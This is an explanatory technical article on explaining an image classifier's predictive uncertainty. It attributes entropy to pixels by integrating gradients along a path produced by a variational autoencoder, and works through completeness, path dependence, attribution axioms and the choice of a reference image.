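# Attributing a classifier's predictive uncertainty to input pixels by integrating along a generative path

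## The question the method answers and the parts it uses

Uncertainty attribution techniques explain why a classifier is unsure about a particular input. They give each part of the input, such as each pixel in an image, a number that measures how much it contributes to the uncertainty. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version for image classifiers. It finds a similar image that the classifier is sure about, moves from that image to the original through a series of realistic images, and records which pixels raise or lower the uncertainty along the way.

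A handwritten digit with a long stem on the right and a loop at the top left that doesn't quite close could be a 4 or a 9. A classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, might give 9 a probability of 0.55 and 4 a probability of 0.45. Most research on explaining classifiers is about which pixels support the predicted class, here the 9. The stem would probably count as strong support, since without it the image might look like a 0 or a 6. But the stem fits a 4 just as well, so it can hardly explain why the two probabilities are so close. The gap in the loop is a much more likely cause, but a map of support for the 9 wouldn't necessarily identify it as the source of the uncertainty.

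### Predictive entropy

For an image $x$, the classifier returns a probability $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$, and these probabilities sum to one. Predictive entropy compresses the list into a single number that grows as the probability spreads out:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c} f_c(x)\,\log f_c(x)$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Two classes with probability 0.5 each give 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.056 nats. A digit classifier's entropy is highest, at 2.303 nats, when all ten classes have probability 0.1. The digit above has an entropy of 0.688 nats, just below the two-class maximum.

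Entropy combines the probabilities of all the classes, which is why Perez and colleagues use it to look for pixels that make the model uncertain. With only two classes, the top probability determines the entropy, so reversing the signs of the predicted class's map is a reasonable way to get an entropy map. This doesn't work with ten classes because the same top probability can occur with different entropies. If the predicted digit has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.693 nats when one other digit has the remaining half and 1.792 nats when the other nine share it equally. A pixel that shifts probability among those other digits can therefore change the entropy a great deal without changing the predicted digit's probability.

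Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct, though. A classifier that puts 0.99 on one digit has an entropy of 0.056 nats whether that digit is right or wrong. That leaves almost nothing to attribute, so explaining confident mistakes requires a different method.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The same entropy can have two causes. The digit may be ambiguous in itself, so more training images would not settle it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Or the digit may be unlike the training images, so the classifier's answer depends on chance details of training. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could in principle reduce.

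The entropy of one network's prediction cannot separate the two, but a set of networks can give some indication. One option is to train the network several times from different starting points. Another is to sample many plausible settings of its weights: Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, stored 300 of them for their MNIST classifier. The usual way to split the entropy comes from Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. Write $f^{(1)}, \dots, f^{(M)}$ for the predictions of $M$ models and $\bar f$ for their mean. Then

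$$\underbrace{H[\bar f\,]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[f^{(m)}]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \text{epistemic}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction, the aleatoric part is the mean of the models' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two. The rows below illustrate this with two models and two digits. In each row, the mean prediction gives each digit a probability of 0.5, so the total stays the same.

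| Model 1 (4, 9) | Model 2 (4, 9) | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |

The first two rows are what one would want. The third is less satisfactory because the models favour different digits, yet the formula classes nearly all of the uncertainty as aleatoric. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, list this among the known criticisms of the split. They also stress that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as aleatoric under one choice of model and epistemic under another. With a single model, the epistemic part is always zero, however little the model has learned.

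Perez and colleagues mostly explain the total predictive uncertainty. They show that the same method can attribute the aleatoric part separately, and that subtracting the aleatoric map from the total map gives an epistemic map.

### Attributions, reference images and gradients

An attribution is a signed number for one pixel. It is positive if the pixel raises the entropy relative to a reference image and negative if the pixel lowers it. An attribution map displays these numbers as colours, arranged in the shape of the image. In an early example, Perez and colleagues applied an older technique to a photograph that a dog-versus-cat classifier was unsure about. They interpreted the positive regions of the map as marking a leash and a human hand.

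The method needs a reference image because assigning blame requires a comparison. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observed that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. A pixel must always have some brightness, so the reference image, written $x^0$, supplies a brightness to stand for the pixel's absence. For class scores, Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-black image. Explaining entropy requires a reference image with an entropy near zero, so that the comparison covers all the uncertainty. Perez and colleagues call $x^0$ the fiducial, and most other authors call it the baseline.

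The last part the method uses is the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the entropy changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay fixed. Standard deep-learning software computes all these rates together. Sundararajan and colleagues used a one-variable example to show why the gradient at $x$ fails as a map on its own. Their function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the variable gets no credit for a rise that it alone produced.

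The gradient of entropy can't explain a two-class prediction when it is most uncertain, which is when an explanation would be most useful. Entropy peaks at a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5, where its slope is zero, so every pixel gets an attribution of zero. Nonzero gradients can also be misleading. Antorán and colleagues moved an uncertain MNIST digit one step in the direction that lowers the entropy fastest. The entropy fell, but the result looked like a digit with noise on it, and the step had changed pixels that are always black in real digits.

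The remedy is to integrate gradients along a whole path from $x^0$ to $x$. Any attribution that does this is a path method. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, is the path method that follows a straight line in pixel space, so every pixel changes at a steady rate from its value in the reference image to its value in the input. If the reference image is black, the image halfway along the path is a dim copy of the input, which may resemble nothing in the training data. Perez and colleagues blame such out-of-distribution images for noise and artefacts in the maps. They want the images along the path to be in-distribution, meaning that they resemble the models' training images.

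### The generator that supplies the path

The method generates those images with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a kind of generative model introduced in Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). One network, the encoder, turns an image into a short list of numbers, called its code. (Strictly, the encoder returns a mean and a spread for each number, and the attribution method starts from the means.) A second network, the decoder, turns a code back into an image. The space of all possible codes, called the latent space, has far fewer dimensions than the image. Antorán and colleagues reduced the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to 20 numbers. For colour photographs of faces, with 49,152 pixel values each, Perez and colleagues used codes of 256 numbers.

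The training objective has two terms. One rewards the decoder for reproducing an image from its code, and the other penalises the encoder for codes that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution around the origin. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the model could give each image a narrow region far from the others, and a code from the empty space between them would decode to meaningless output. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) describes the extreme case of too much weight on the penalty, in which the encoder returns the same distribution for every image and the code carries little information about any of them.

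Empty regions in the latent space matter because the attribution method follows a straight line between two codes. If the space has no large holes, each point on that line decodes to a plausible image, and the decoded images form the generative path. On MNIST, the path runs from a clean digit through increasingly ambiguous digits to the uncertain one. The straight line in latent space therefore becomes a curve in pixel space, and the method takes gradients at images somewhat like those the classifier was trained on.

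### Where the idea came from

The method combines older parts. Integrated gradients dates from 2017 and was used to explain only class scores. Sundararajan and colleagues noted that economists already used the same formula to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants, a helpful analogy for dividing entropy among pixels. They also argued that the straight line was the canonical path. That argument needs some care because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, though they themselves establish uniqueness under other sets of conditions.

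The work on uncertainty started from a different question, which Antorán and colleagues phrased as "Which input patterns lead my prediction to be uncertain?" They explained the uncertainty rather than the prediction because an uncertain prediction may well be wrong, and it may depend more on the network's random initial weights than on the image. Explaining why the network chose 9 over 4 could therefore reveal very little. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), searches the latent space of a VAE for a similar image with lower uncertainty and displays the difference between the two images.

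However, the change in a pixel's brightness between the two images doesn't measure its contribution to the entropy, because a pixel can change a lot and hardly matter to the classifier. Perez and colleagues, at the company Featurespace, argued that existing methods left each pixel's contribution to guesswork or to a plain comparison of images. They kept the search for a similar image that the classifier is more certain about, and added the path integral to calculate how much each pixel contributes. The published version, *Attribution of predictive uncertainties in classification models* (2022), appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

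The field is now called explainable uncertainty quantification. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) reviews its methods, most of which adapt ordinary feature attribution to uncertainty estimates. Some explain the variance of an ensemble's predictions, whereas Perez and colleagues explain entropy. The field is still small, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe the explanation of uncertainty estimates as under-explored.

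### The procedure in five steps

1. Train the generator. Fit a VAE to images of the same kind as the classifier's training images. The classifier itself stays as it is.

2. Find the reference image. Encode the input $x$, then adjust the code by gradient descent until the decoded image still resembles $x$ but the classifier gives nearly all the probability to the class it predicted for $x$. For the digit at the start, this should be a clean 9 of much the same shape.

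3. Reconstruct the input. Go back to the encoded input and adjust the code again, this time without any demand for certainty. The decoded result is about as close to $x$ as the generator can come while its code remains a typical one.

4. Integrate. Draw a straight line between the two codes and decode a series of points along it. At each point, multiply the entropy gradient for every pixel by the small change in that pixel, and add up the products pixel by pixel. Then do the same along the residual segment, the short straight path in pixel space from the reconstruction to $x$ itself.

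5. Check the sum. The attributions should add up to $H(x) - H(x^0)$, a property that goes by the name of completeness. If the ambiguous digit has an entropy of 0.688 nats and the clean 9 has 0.056, the whole map should total 0.632. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended this check for integrated gradients, with more points along the path as the cure for a mismatch.

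## How the integral divides entropy, and what completeness guarantees

The gradient theorem ensures that the pixels' attributions add up to the rise in entropy from the reference image to the input, but each pixel's share depends on the integration path.

### From small steps to an integral

Let $\alpha$ run from 0 at the reference image to 1 at the input, and write $x_i(\alpha)$ for the brightness of pixel $i$ at that point. In the method of Perez and colleagues a decoder supplies most of the images along the way, but the argument works for any unbroken path. Over a short step, pixel $i$ changes by $\Delta x_i$ and the entropy changes by approximately

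$$\Delta H \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\,\Delta x_i$$

Each term belongs to one pixel. Suppose the entropy rises by 0.5 nats per unit of brightness at some pixel. If the pixel brightens by 0.02 during the step, its term is 0.01 nats, and if it darkens by 0.02, its term is −0.01 nats. The sign therefore depends both on whether the entropy rises or falls with the pixel's brightness and on whether the pixel brightens or darkens during the step.

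Adding up one pixel's terms over the whole path, and letting the steps shrink, gives its attribution:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\big(x(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

On a straight line, each pixel changes at a constant rate, $x_i - x_i^0$. This factor can move outside the integral, which gives the formula for integrated gradients. On a curve, the rate can vary, so the factor has to stay inside the integral.

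Completeness follows from adding the attributions of all the pixels:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = \int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}H\big(x(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha = H(x) - H(x^0)$$

By the chain rule, the sum inside the integral is the rate at which the entropy changes along the path. By the gradient theorem, integrating this rate gives the net change in entropy between the endpoints. This total is the same for every path between those endpoints, but each pixel's share of it depends on the path. Similarly, every route from a car park to a summit gains the same height, but the amount gained while heading east rather than north differs between routes.

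Perez and colleagues justify completeness by appealing to "path independence". The total is the same on every path, but a single pixel's share is the same only if the pixels don't interact, meaning that the effect of brightening one pixel doesn't depend on how bright the others are. Image classifiers respond to combinations of pixels, so the pixels usually do interact.

The completeness formula in their paper also contains a slip. It equates the entropy with $\int_0^1 \nabla H(\delta_\psi(\alpha))\,d\alpha$, where $\delta_\psi$ is the generative path, and so leaves out the path's own rate of change. Without that factor, the integral is a list of average gradients, one per pixel, and not a number of nats. The corrected version is

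$$H(\hat x) - H(x^0) = \int_0^1 \nabla H\big(\delta_\psi(\alpha)\big)\cdot \frac{d\delta_\psi}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

where $\hat x$ is the decoder's reconstruction of the input. Their formula for the individual attributions does include the missing factor, so the slip affects the statement of the property and not the method. The left side stops at $\hat x$ because the generative path ends there. The residual segment adds the remaining $H(x) - H(\hat x)$, and the two parts together make up the full difference. Perez and colleagues write the total simply as $H(x)$, since they choose a reference image whose entropy is close to zero.

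Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These units create kinks where the gradient jumps. The pixel attributions still sum to the change in entropy between the ends of the path, as long as the path crosses the kinks without running along any of them.

### How entropy responds to the class scores

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Write $a_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ for its probability. Raising one logit increases that class's probability and takes the same amount from the others:

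$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_k} = p_c(\delta_{ck} - p_k)$$

Here $\delta_{ck}$ is 1 when $c = k$ and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the derivative of the entropy gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial a_k} = -\sum_c (\log p_c + 1)\,\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

The 1 drops out because changes in the probabilities always sum to zero. The gradient for a pixel is the sum, over classes, of each class's value times the pixel's effect on that class's logit.

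The quantity $-\log p_k$ measures how surprising it would be if class $k$ were correct, and $H$ is the average surprise. Raising a logit therefore raises the entropy if its class is more surprising than average and lowers it if the class is less surprising. For the ambiguous digit, with probabilities 0.55 for a 9 and 0.45 for a 4, the gradient is +0.050 nats per unit for the 4's logit and −0.050 for the 9's.

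Both numbers are small because this digit is close to the two-class tie at which the gradient vanishes. The gradient also vanishes when ten classes each have probability 0.1, because every class is then as surprising as the average, so $\log p_k + H$ is zero for all of them. When the classifier is almost certain, the gradient is again close to zero, because the leading class's log probability and the entropy are both near zero, and the other classes' terms are multiplied by probabilities near zero.

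With two classes, only the difference $a$ between their logits matters. If $p$ is the probability of the class that $a$ favours when positive, the gradient simplifies to

$$\frac{dH}{da} = -a\,p\,(1-p)$$

| Logit difference $a$ | Probability $p$ | Entropy (nats) | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.191 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.210 |
| 1.54 | 0.823 | 0.466 | 0.224 |
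| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.663 | 0.118 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |

The gradient is largest near $a = 1.54$, where the classifier gives its preferred class a probability of about 0.82. A path from $a = 4$ to $a = 0$ gains 0.603 nats of entropy, half of it before that probability falls below 0.86 and only 0.030 nats as it falls from 0.62 to 0.50. An integrated map therefore mostly records how the classifier lost confidence along the path to the input.

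### Two pixels and four paths

An imaginary classifier with two classes, A and B, and an image of only two pixels is enough to show how the route affects the shares. Let the logit in favour of A be

$$a = 4 - 6x_1 + 2x_2$$

Brightening $x_1$ pushes the prediction towards B, and brightening $x_2$ pushes it towards A. The reference image is (0, 0), where A has a probability of 0.982 and the entropy is 0.090 nats. The input is (1, 1), where the classes tie and the entropy is 0.693 nats. For any path between them, the pixel attributions must sum to the difference, 0.603 nats.

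| Path | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.905 | −0.302 | 0.603 |
| Curve with $x_1 = \alpha$, $x_2 = \alpha^2$ | 0.875 | −0.272 | 0.603 |
| Change $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0.275 | 0.328 | 0.603 |
| Change $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 0.676 | −0.073 | 0.603 |

Along the straight line, $a$ falls by 4, with $x_1$ contributing −6 and $x_2$ contributing +2. These proportions are the same at every point, so $x_1$'s share is 1.5 times the total and $x_2$'s is −0.5 times the total.

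Changing $x_2$ first takes the image to (0, 1), where $a$ is 6 and the entropy is only 0.017 nats. The classifier was already confident in A and becomes more so, so $x_2$ gets a negative share. Changing $x_1$ first takes the image to (1, 0), where $a$ is −2 and the classifier favours B. Brightening $x_2$ then brings the classes to a tie, and the entropy rises from 0.365 to 0.693 nats. The pixel has the same effect on the logit either way, but whether that raises or lowers the entropy depends on which class is ahead.

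This dependence on the path arises only because entropy is a nonlinear function of the logit. The logit is a sum of one term per pixel, so attributing it would give −6 to $x_1$ and +2 to $x_2$ on every path. Pixels therefore interact in a classifier's entropy even when they do not interact in its logits.

The sign of $x_2$'s share is more stable if A stays ahead throughout, because the share is then negative on every path along which $x_2$ only brightens. Perez and colleagues require the reference image to have the same predicted class as the input, which makes it less likely that another class takes the lead along the way. But this requirement applies only to the two ends, so a path could still pass through images that the classifier assigns to another class.

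Paths other than these four can give different splits. On a monotone path, each pixel only brightens or only darkens, and the share of $x_2$ can be anything from −0.448 to 0.330 nats. If pixels can reverse direction, the share has no limit, because each loop around the edge of the square moves 0.401 nats from one pixel to the other without changing the total. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, used the same kind of loop on the function $x_1x_2$. The straight-line path gives the split (0.5, 0.5), and adding $n$ loops around the square changes it to $(0.5 + n,\ 0.5 - n)$, which is complete for every $n$.

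There is no reason for a generative path to run in circles, and a good one is much shorter than these examples. But if a method relies on a curve, the choice of curve has to be justified, and completeness doesn't justify it. Perez and colleagues justify theirs by arguing that the images along it look realistic, which is an argument about the generator and the training data.

### What a fixed total is good for

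Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, which are measured in nats, at a value that anyone can calculate from two runs of the classifier. If the pixels around the gap in an ambiguous 9 contribute 0.4 nats, for example, that amount can be compared with the image's total of 0.632. A map that only ranks the pixels would look the same for a slightly uncertain image and a very uncertain one. The attribution of a whole stroke is the sum of the attributions of its pixels.

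The numerical check at the end of the procedure also uses the known total. On the straight line in the two-pixel example, the trapezoidal rule, which averages the values at the two ends of each step, gives 0.577 nats with four steps and 0.597 with eight, against the correct 0.603. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) state in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* that, for smooth models, the error of a simpler sum, which evaluates the gradient at one end of each step, shrinks in proportion to the number of points.

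A gap that doesn't shrink as the number of points grows indicates a mistake in the formula. If a programmer copied the printed formula without the path's rate of change, the pixel attributions along the curve in the two-pixel example would sum to 0.583 nats, however fine the steps. The same mistake would go unnoticed on the straight line, because both pixels change at a rate of exactly 1 there. Errors in individual pixels can also cancel in the sum, so passing the check is necessary for a correct map but doesn't prove that the map is correct.

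Not every path-based method satisfies completeness. Kamalov and colleagues average integrated gradients over many reference images spread along the straight line, and prove that this is the same as giving less weight to gradients near the original reference. If the reference images are evenly spread, the weight rises steadily from 0 at the original reference to 1 at the input. They show that this cuts the variance caused by noisy gradients to a third, provided that the noise at different points is unrelated. But the weighted shares no longer add up to the difference in entropy between the input and the original reference. In the two-pixel example, they are 0.464 and −0.155, which total 0.309 nats and leave 0.294 nats unexplained. This shortfall is the average entropy along the path minus the entropy of the reference image.

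### What the total leaves open

Multiplying both of those weighted shares by 1.95 would make them complete. Any map whose sum isn't zero can pass the check after rescaling. For example, the change in brightness between the reference and the input is 1 for both pixels. Multiplying these changes by 0.3015 gives each pixel 0.302 nats and the right total, although the pixels have opposite effects on the logit and the calculation used nothing about the classifier except the two entropies. Completeness is informative about a method only if the sum is right without rescaling, and even then it doesn't show that the total is divided correctly between the pixels.

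Positive and negative shares can also cancel. On the straight line, $x_1$ has a share of 0.905 nats, although the entropy of a two-class prediction can't exceed 0.693 nats. The negative share of $x_2$ brings the sum back down. The shares are 150% and −50% of the rise in entropy, so they can't be ordinary fractions of the uncertainty. In a photograph, which has tens of thousands of pixel values, the positive and negative shares could each add up to several times the total, even when the total is reasonable. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately, along with the net total, would reveal this.

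A pixel's share also doesn't predict what would happen if someone changed that pixel. Starting from the input (1, 1), resetting only $x_1$ to 0 lowers the entropy by 0.676 nats, and resetting only $x_2$ lowers it by 0.328. On the straight line, however, $x_2$ has a share of −0.302, which could wrongly suggest that the pixel was holding the uncertainty down. The numbers differ because the reset compares two images that differ only in $x_2$, while the share adds up the effects of $x_2$ as both pixels changed together. The effects of the two resets add up to 1.004 nats, so they aren't a division of the 0.603 nats.

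Resets of this kind change only the classifier's input, so they don't by themselves support causal claims about the world. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions. Perez and colleagues make no causal claims for their method, and say explicitly that their counterfactual reference image is unrelated to causal inference.

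Sarpong and Commey also use a two-input example to show that valid attributions can disagree. For the function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) from the reference (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the reference (1, 0), and both are correct for their own reference. They conclude that an attribution has meaning only together with the choices behind it, and recommend that authors report those choices. For a generative entropy map, these would include the reference image, the path, and the classifier.

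### Which other axioms survive on a curve

In attribution research, an axiom is a property that a method ought to have, such as completeness. Perez and colleagues claim that their method satisfies two other axioms, and they refer to earlier work for the details.

One is the dummy axiom, which requires a pixel that never affects the classifier's output to get zero attribution. The gradient for such a pixel is zero everywhere, so its integral is zero along any path, however much the pixel's value changes. A pixel that the classifier depends on heavily can also get zero, either because its effects cancel or because its brightness never changes along the path.

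The other is implementation invariance, which requires two classifiers to get the same map if they return the same probabilities for every image, even if their internal structures differ. The integral meets this condition when the path is the same, because it uses only the gradients of the classifier as a mathematical function. The generator must also be the same, since two different VAEs could produce different paths for one classifier, and the maps could then differ without violating the axiom.

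Linearity also holds when the path is fixed. If the explained quantity is a sum of two parts, its map is the sum of their maps. Perez and colleagues rely on this when they subtract the aleatoric map from the total uncertainty map to get the epistemic one, which works only if the two maps share a path. Linearity doesn't extend to averaging classifiers, because the entropy of an averaged prediction isn't the average of the individual predictions' entropies.

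Symmetry is less certain to hold. It requires two pixels to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the classifier's output and they are equally bright in the reference image and equally bright in the input. A curved path can violate this. For instance, replace the logit in the example with $a = 4 - 2x_1 - 2x_2$, which is symmetric in the two pixels and has the same values as the original logit at both ends of the path. The straight line gives each pixel 0.302 nats. The curve with $x_1 = \alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha^2$ gives 0.288 to $x_1$ and 0.315 to $x_2$, because more of the change in $x_2$ happens where the gradient is steep.

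A curved path can still preserve symmetry if the two pixels remain equal at every point along it. Zhuo and Ge (2024) use this condition to prove symmetry for their method, *IG²*, which builds its path from the network's gradients, so interchangeable inputs always change together. A decoder doesn't guarantee that the two pixels stay equal, and Perez and colleagues don't claim symmetry. The loss is probably minor for images, since few classifiers treat two pixels as exactly interchangeable.

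### Pixels that are the same at both ends

Curved and straight paths differ most visibly in how they treat pixels that have the same brightness in the reference image and the input. On a monotone path, such as a straight line, the brightness of these pixels never changes, so their attribution is zero. On a path with reversals, a pixel's brightness can change and then return to its starting value. The entropy may respond differently to the two changes, which would give the pixel a nonzero attribution.

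Lundstrom and colleagues give a minimal example using the function $x_1x_2$. The path runs from the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 0) through the corners (0, 1) and (1, 1). Raising $x_2$ has no effect because $x_1$ is zero. Raising $x_1$ then lifts the function from 0 to 1, and lowering $x_2$ returns it to 0. The attributions are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, although $x_2$ is zero at both ends of the path and the function has not changed overall.

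Entropy behaves the same way. With the original two-pixel classifier and the same route from (0, 0) to (1, 0), $x_2$ starts and finishes at 0 but is attributed −0.401 nats. In an image, this could happen wherever a stroke passes over a pixel as the digit changes shape. The pixel would be black in both the clean 9 and the ambiguous digit, yet have a colour in the map. Its effect on the entropy along the route could justify that colour, but someone comparing the two end images would find nothing at that spot to explain it.

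Reversals also mean that completeness does not guarantee sensitivity. Sensitivity requires that if two images differ in a single pixel and have different entropies, that pixel receives some of the credit. Sarpong and Commey list sensitivity as a consequence of completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues show that this inference needs a further condition, such as a monotone path. Without such a condition, the unchanged pixels may also receive credit, so the changed pixel's share could be zero even though the shares add up to the difference in entropy.

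### How far the cost-sharing theory reaches

The theory behind path methods comes from the economic problem of dividing a joint cost that depends on what each participant demands. Friedman proved the central theorem in *Paths and Consistency in Additive Cost Sharing* (2004). As Lundstrom and colleagues restate it, a way of dividing the cost satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average over monotone paths.

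The theorem assumes that demands and cost both start from zero, that cost is a smooth function of demand and never falls as demand rises, and that nobody receives a negative share. These assumptions make sense for costs, but entropy breaks several of them. Brightening a pixel can lower entropy, the reference image is not all zeros, and negative attributions are an essential part of the map.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the theorem to neural networks and concluded that only path methods satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this does not follow if "path methods" means averages over monotone paths, as it does in Friedman's theorem. A method that integrates along a path with reversals satisfies all the listed axioms, but the attribution of −1 shows that it can't be such an average. They say it is an open question whether some method satisfies the axioms without using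 any paths.

They repair the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the function never decreases as any input moves from its reference value towards its final value, the axiom requires that no input gets a negative attribution. Averages over monotone paths are then again the only methods that satisfy the axioms, at least for smooth functions. The result extends to networks with ReLU units if almost none of the paths run along kinks.

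This repaired theorem usually won't cover a generative path, because decoded pixels can brighten and then darken. Completeness and the dummy axiom still hold, since both follow directly from the integral on any path. But the method's supporters can't argue that reasonable axioms lead only to this curve, so they have to defend it by how well its maps perform.

The axioms also guarantee little about stability. For networks with ReLU units, Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can fail to be Lipschitz continuous, so the change in the map can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in the image. If the gradient varies smoothly enough, the change in the map does stay within a fixed multiple. These results are for straight lines with a fixed reference image. When a method searches for a new reference and path for each input, abrupt changes in either can also make the map change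 abruptly.

### What the impossibility theorems imply

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attribution methods can't be relied on to predict what happens when someone alters the input, though many people would like to use attribution maps this way. The result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

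They treat the problem as a test. A user sees only the attribution and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the input, for example whether its output rises or falls as one feature increases. Specificity is the rate of correct answers when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is the rate when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the map and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both. For any complete and linear method, the theorem gives

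$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

which is no better than guessing. The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input and still get the same attribution. It can do this because completeness ties the attribution to the model's output at the reference, which may be far away. Adjusting the model out there can produce any attribution one likes without changing anything near the input.

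The theorem's two main assumptions are that the feature's reference value lies outside the neighbourhood in question and that the class of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet. The reference also stays fixed while the model varies.

Perez and colleagues' method doesn't fit this description exactly. It uses the classifier to choose the reference image, which must have almost no entropy, so nobody can freely adjust the value there. Many pixels also have nearly the same brightness in the reference as in the input, which violates the assumption about distance for all but the smallest neighbourhoods. The theorem is therefore not a direct proof against generative entropy maps.

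The underlying difficulty remains, however. If the entropy depends on a single pixel, and is zero at the reference and 0.5 nats at the input, any path method attributes 0.5 nats to that pixel. The attribution is the same whether the entropy is rising as the pixel reaches its final brightness or peaked just before and is now falling. Requiring zero entropy at the reference does not help distinguish these cases if the search finds the same reference image in both.

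The original two-pixel classifier shows this too. On the straight line, $x_1$ has a large positive share, but increasing it from 1 to 1.1 lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.650 nats, and decreasing it to 0.9 also lowers it. Entropy is at its maximum at this input, so every small change that breaks the tie reduces the uncertainty.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since worst cases may not be typical. For a simple family of one-variable functions with a randomly chosen coefficient, they prove that the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the true local slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested the attributions on 20 examples per network. For images, they sampled ten pixels, shifted each by up to a tenth of its range, and compared the change in output with the change implied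 by the attribution. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing.

On image data, though, so did the plain gradient and the other local methods in the comparison. The experiment is therefore no reason to return to plain gradients for images, even though Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Their experiments also used ordinary model outputs and single pixels, whereas people usually read entropy maps by region. The theory extends to groups of features, but the image experiment didn't test them.

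Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns only the use of complete and linear attributions to infer how a model behaves near an input. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem does not undermine the division of $H(x) - H(x^0)$ as an account of what happened along a particular path.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about changes to the input by making the changes and running the model again. For example, one can fill in the gap in an ambiguous 9 and recompute the entropy to see whether this resolves the classifier's uncertainty. An attribution map can help in choosing which pixels to change.

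## Choosing a reference image the classifier is sure about

An entropy map divides $H(x) - H(x^0)$ among the pixels, so it leaves out whatever entropy the reference image has. With a reference at 0.4 nats, the map of the ambiguous 9 accounts for only 0.288 of the digit's 0.688 nats. If the reference is as uncertain as the digit, the attributions sum to zero, and if it is more uncertain, they sum to a negative number. The map is meant to explain why the classifier is unsure of the digit, but a map with a negative total mainly explains why the classifier is surer of the digit than of the reference.

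Besides having low entropy, the reference has to resemble the input. Any clean 0 from the MNIST training set would bring the total close to 0.688 nats, but the map would then have to cover every difference between the 0 and the ambiguous digit, and most of those differences have nothing to do with whether the digit is a 4 or a 9. The usual references for class scores tend to lack low entropy, resemblance to the input, or both.

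### Black, white and blurred references

In an article about the method, Featurespace explained that a classifier is likely to score all classes about equally on a black image. Such an image is a sensible reference for explaining why one score is high, but its entropy is commonly very high. If a digit classifier spread its probability evenly over ten classes on a black reference, the attributions for the ambiguous 9 would total 0.688 − 2.303 = −1.615 nats. When Featurespace tried ordinary integrated gradients on MNIST digits and photographs of faces, the entropy maps were poor and confusing.

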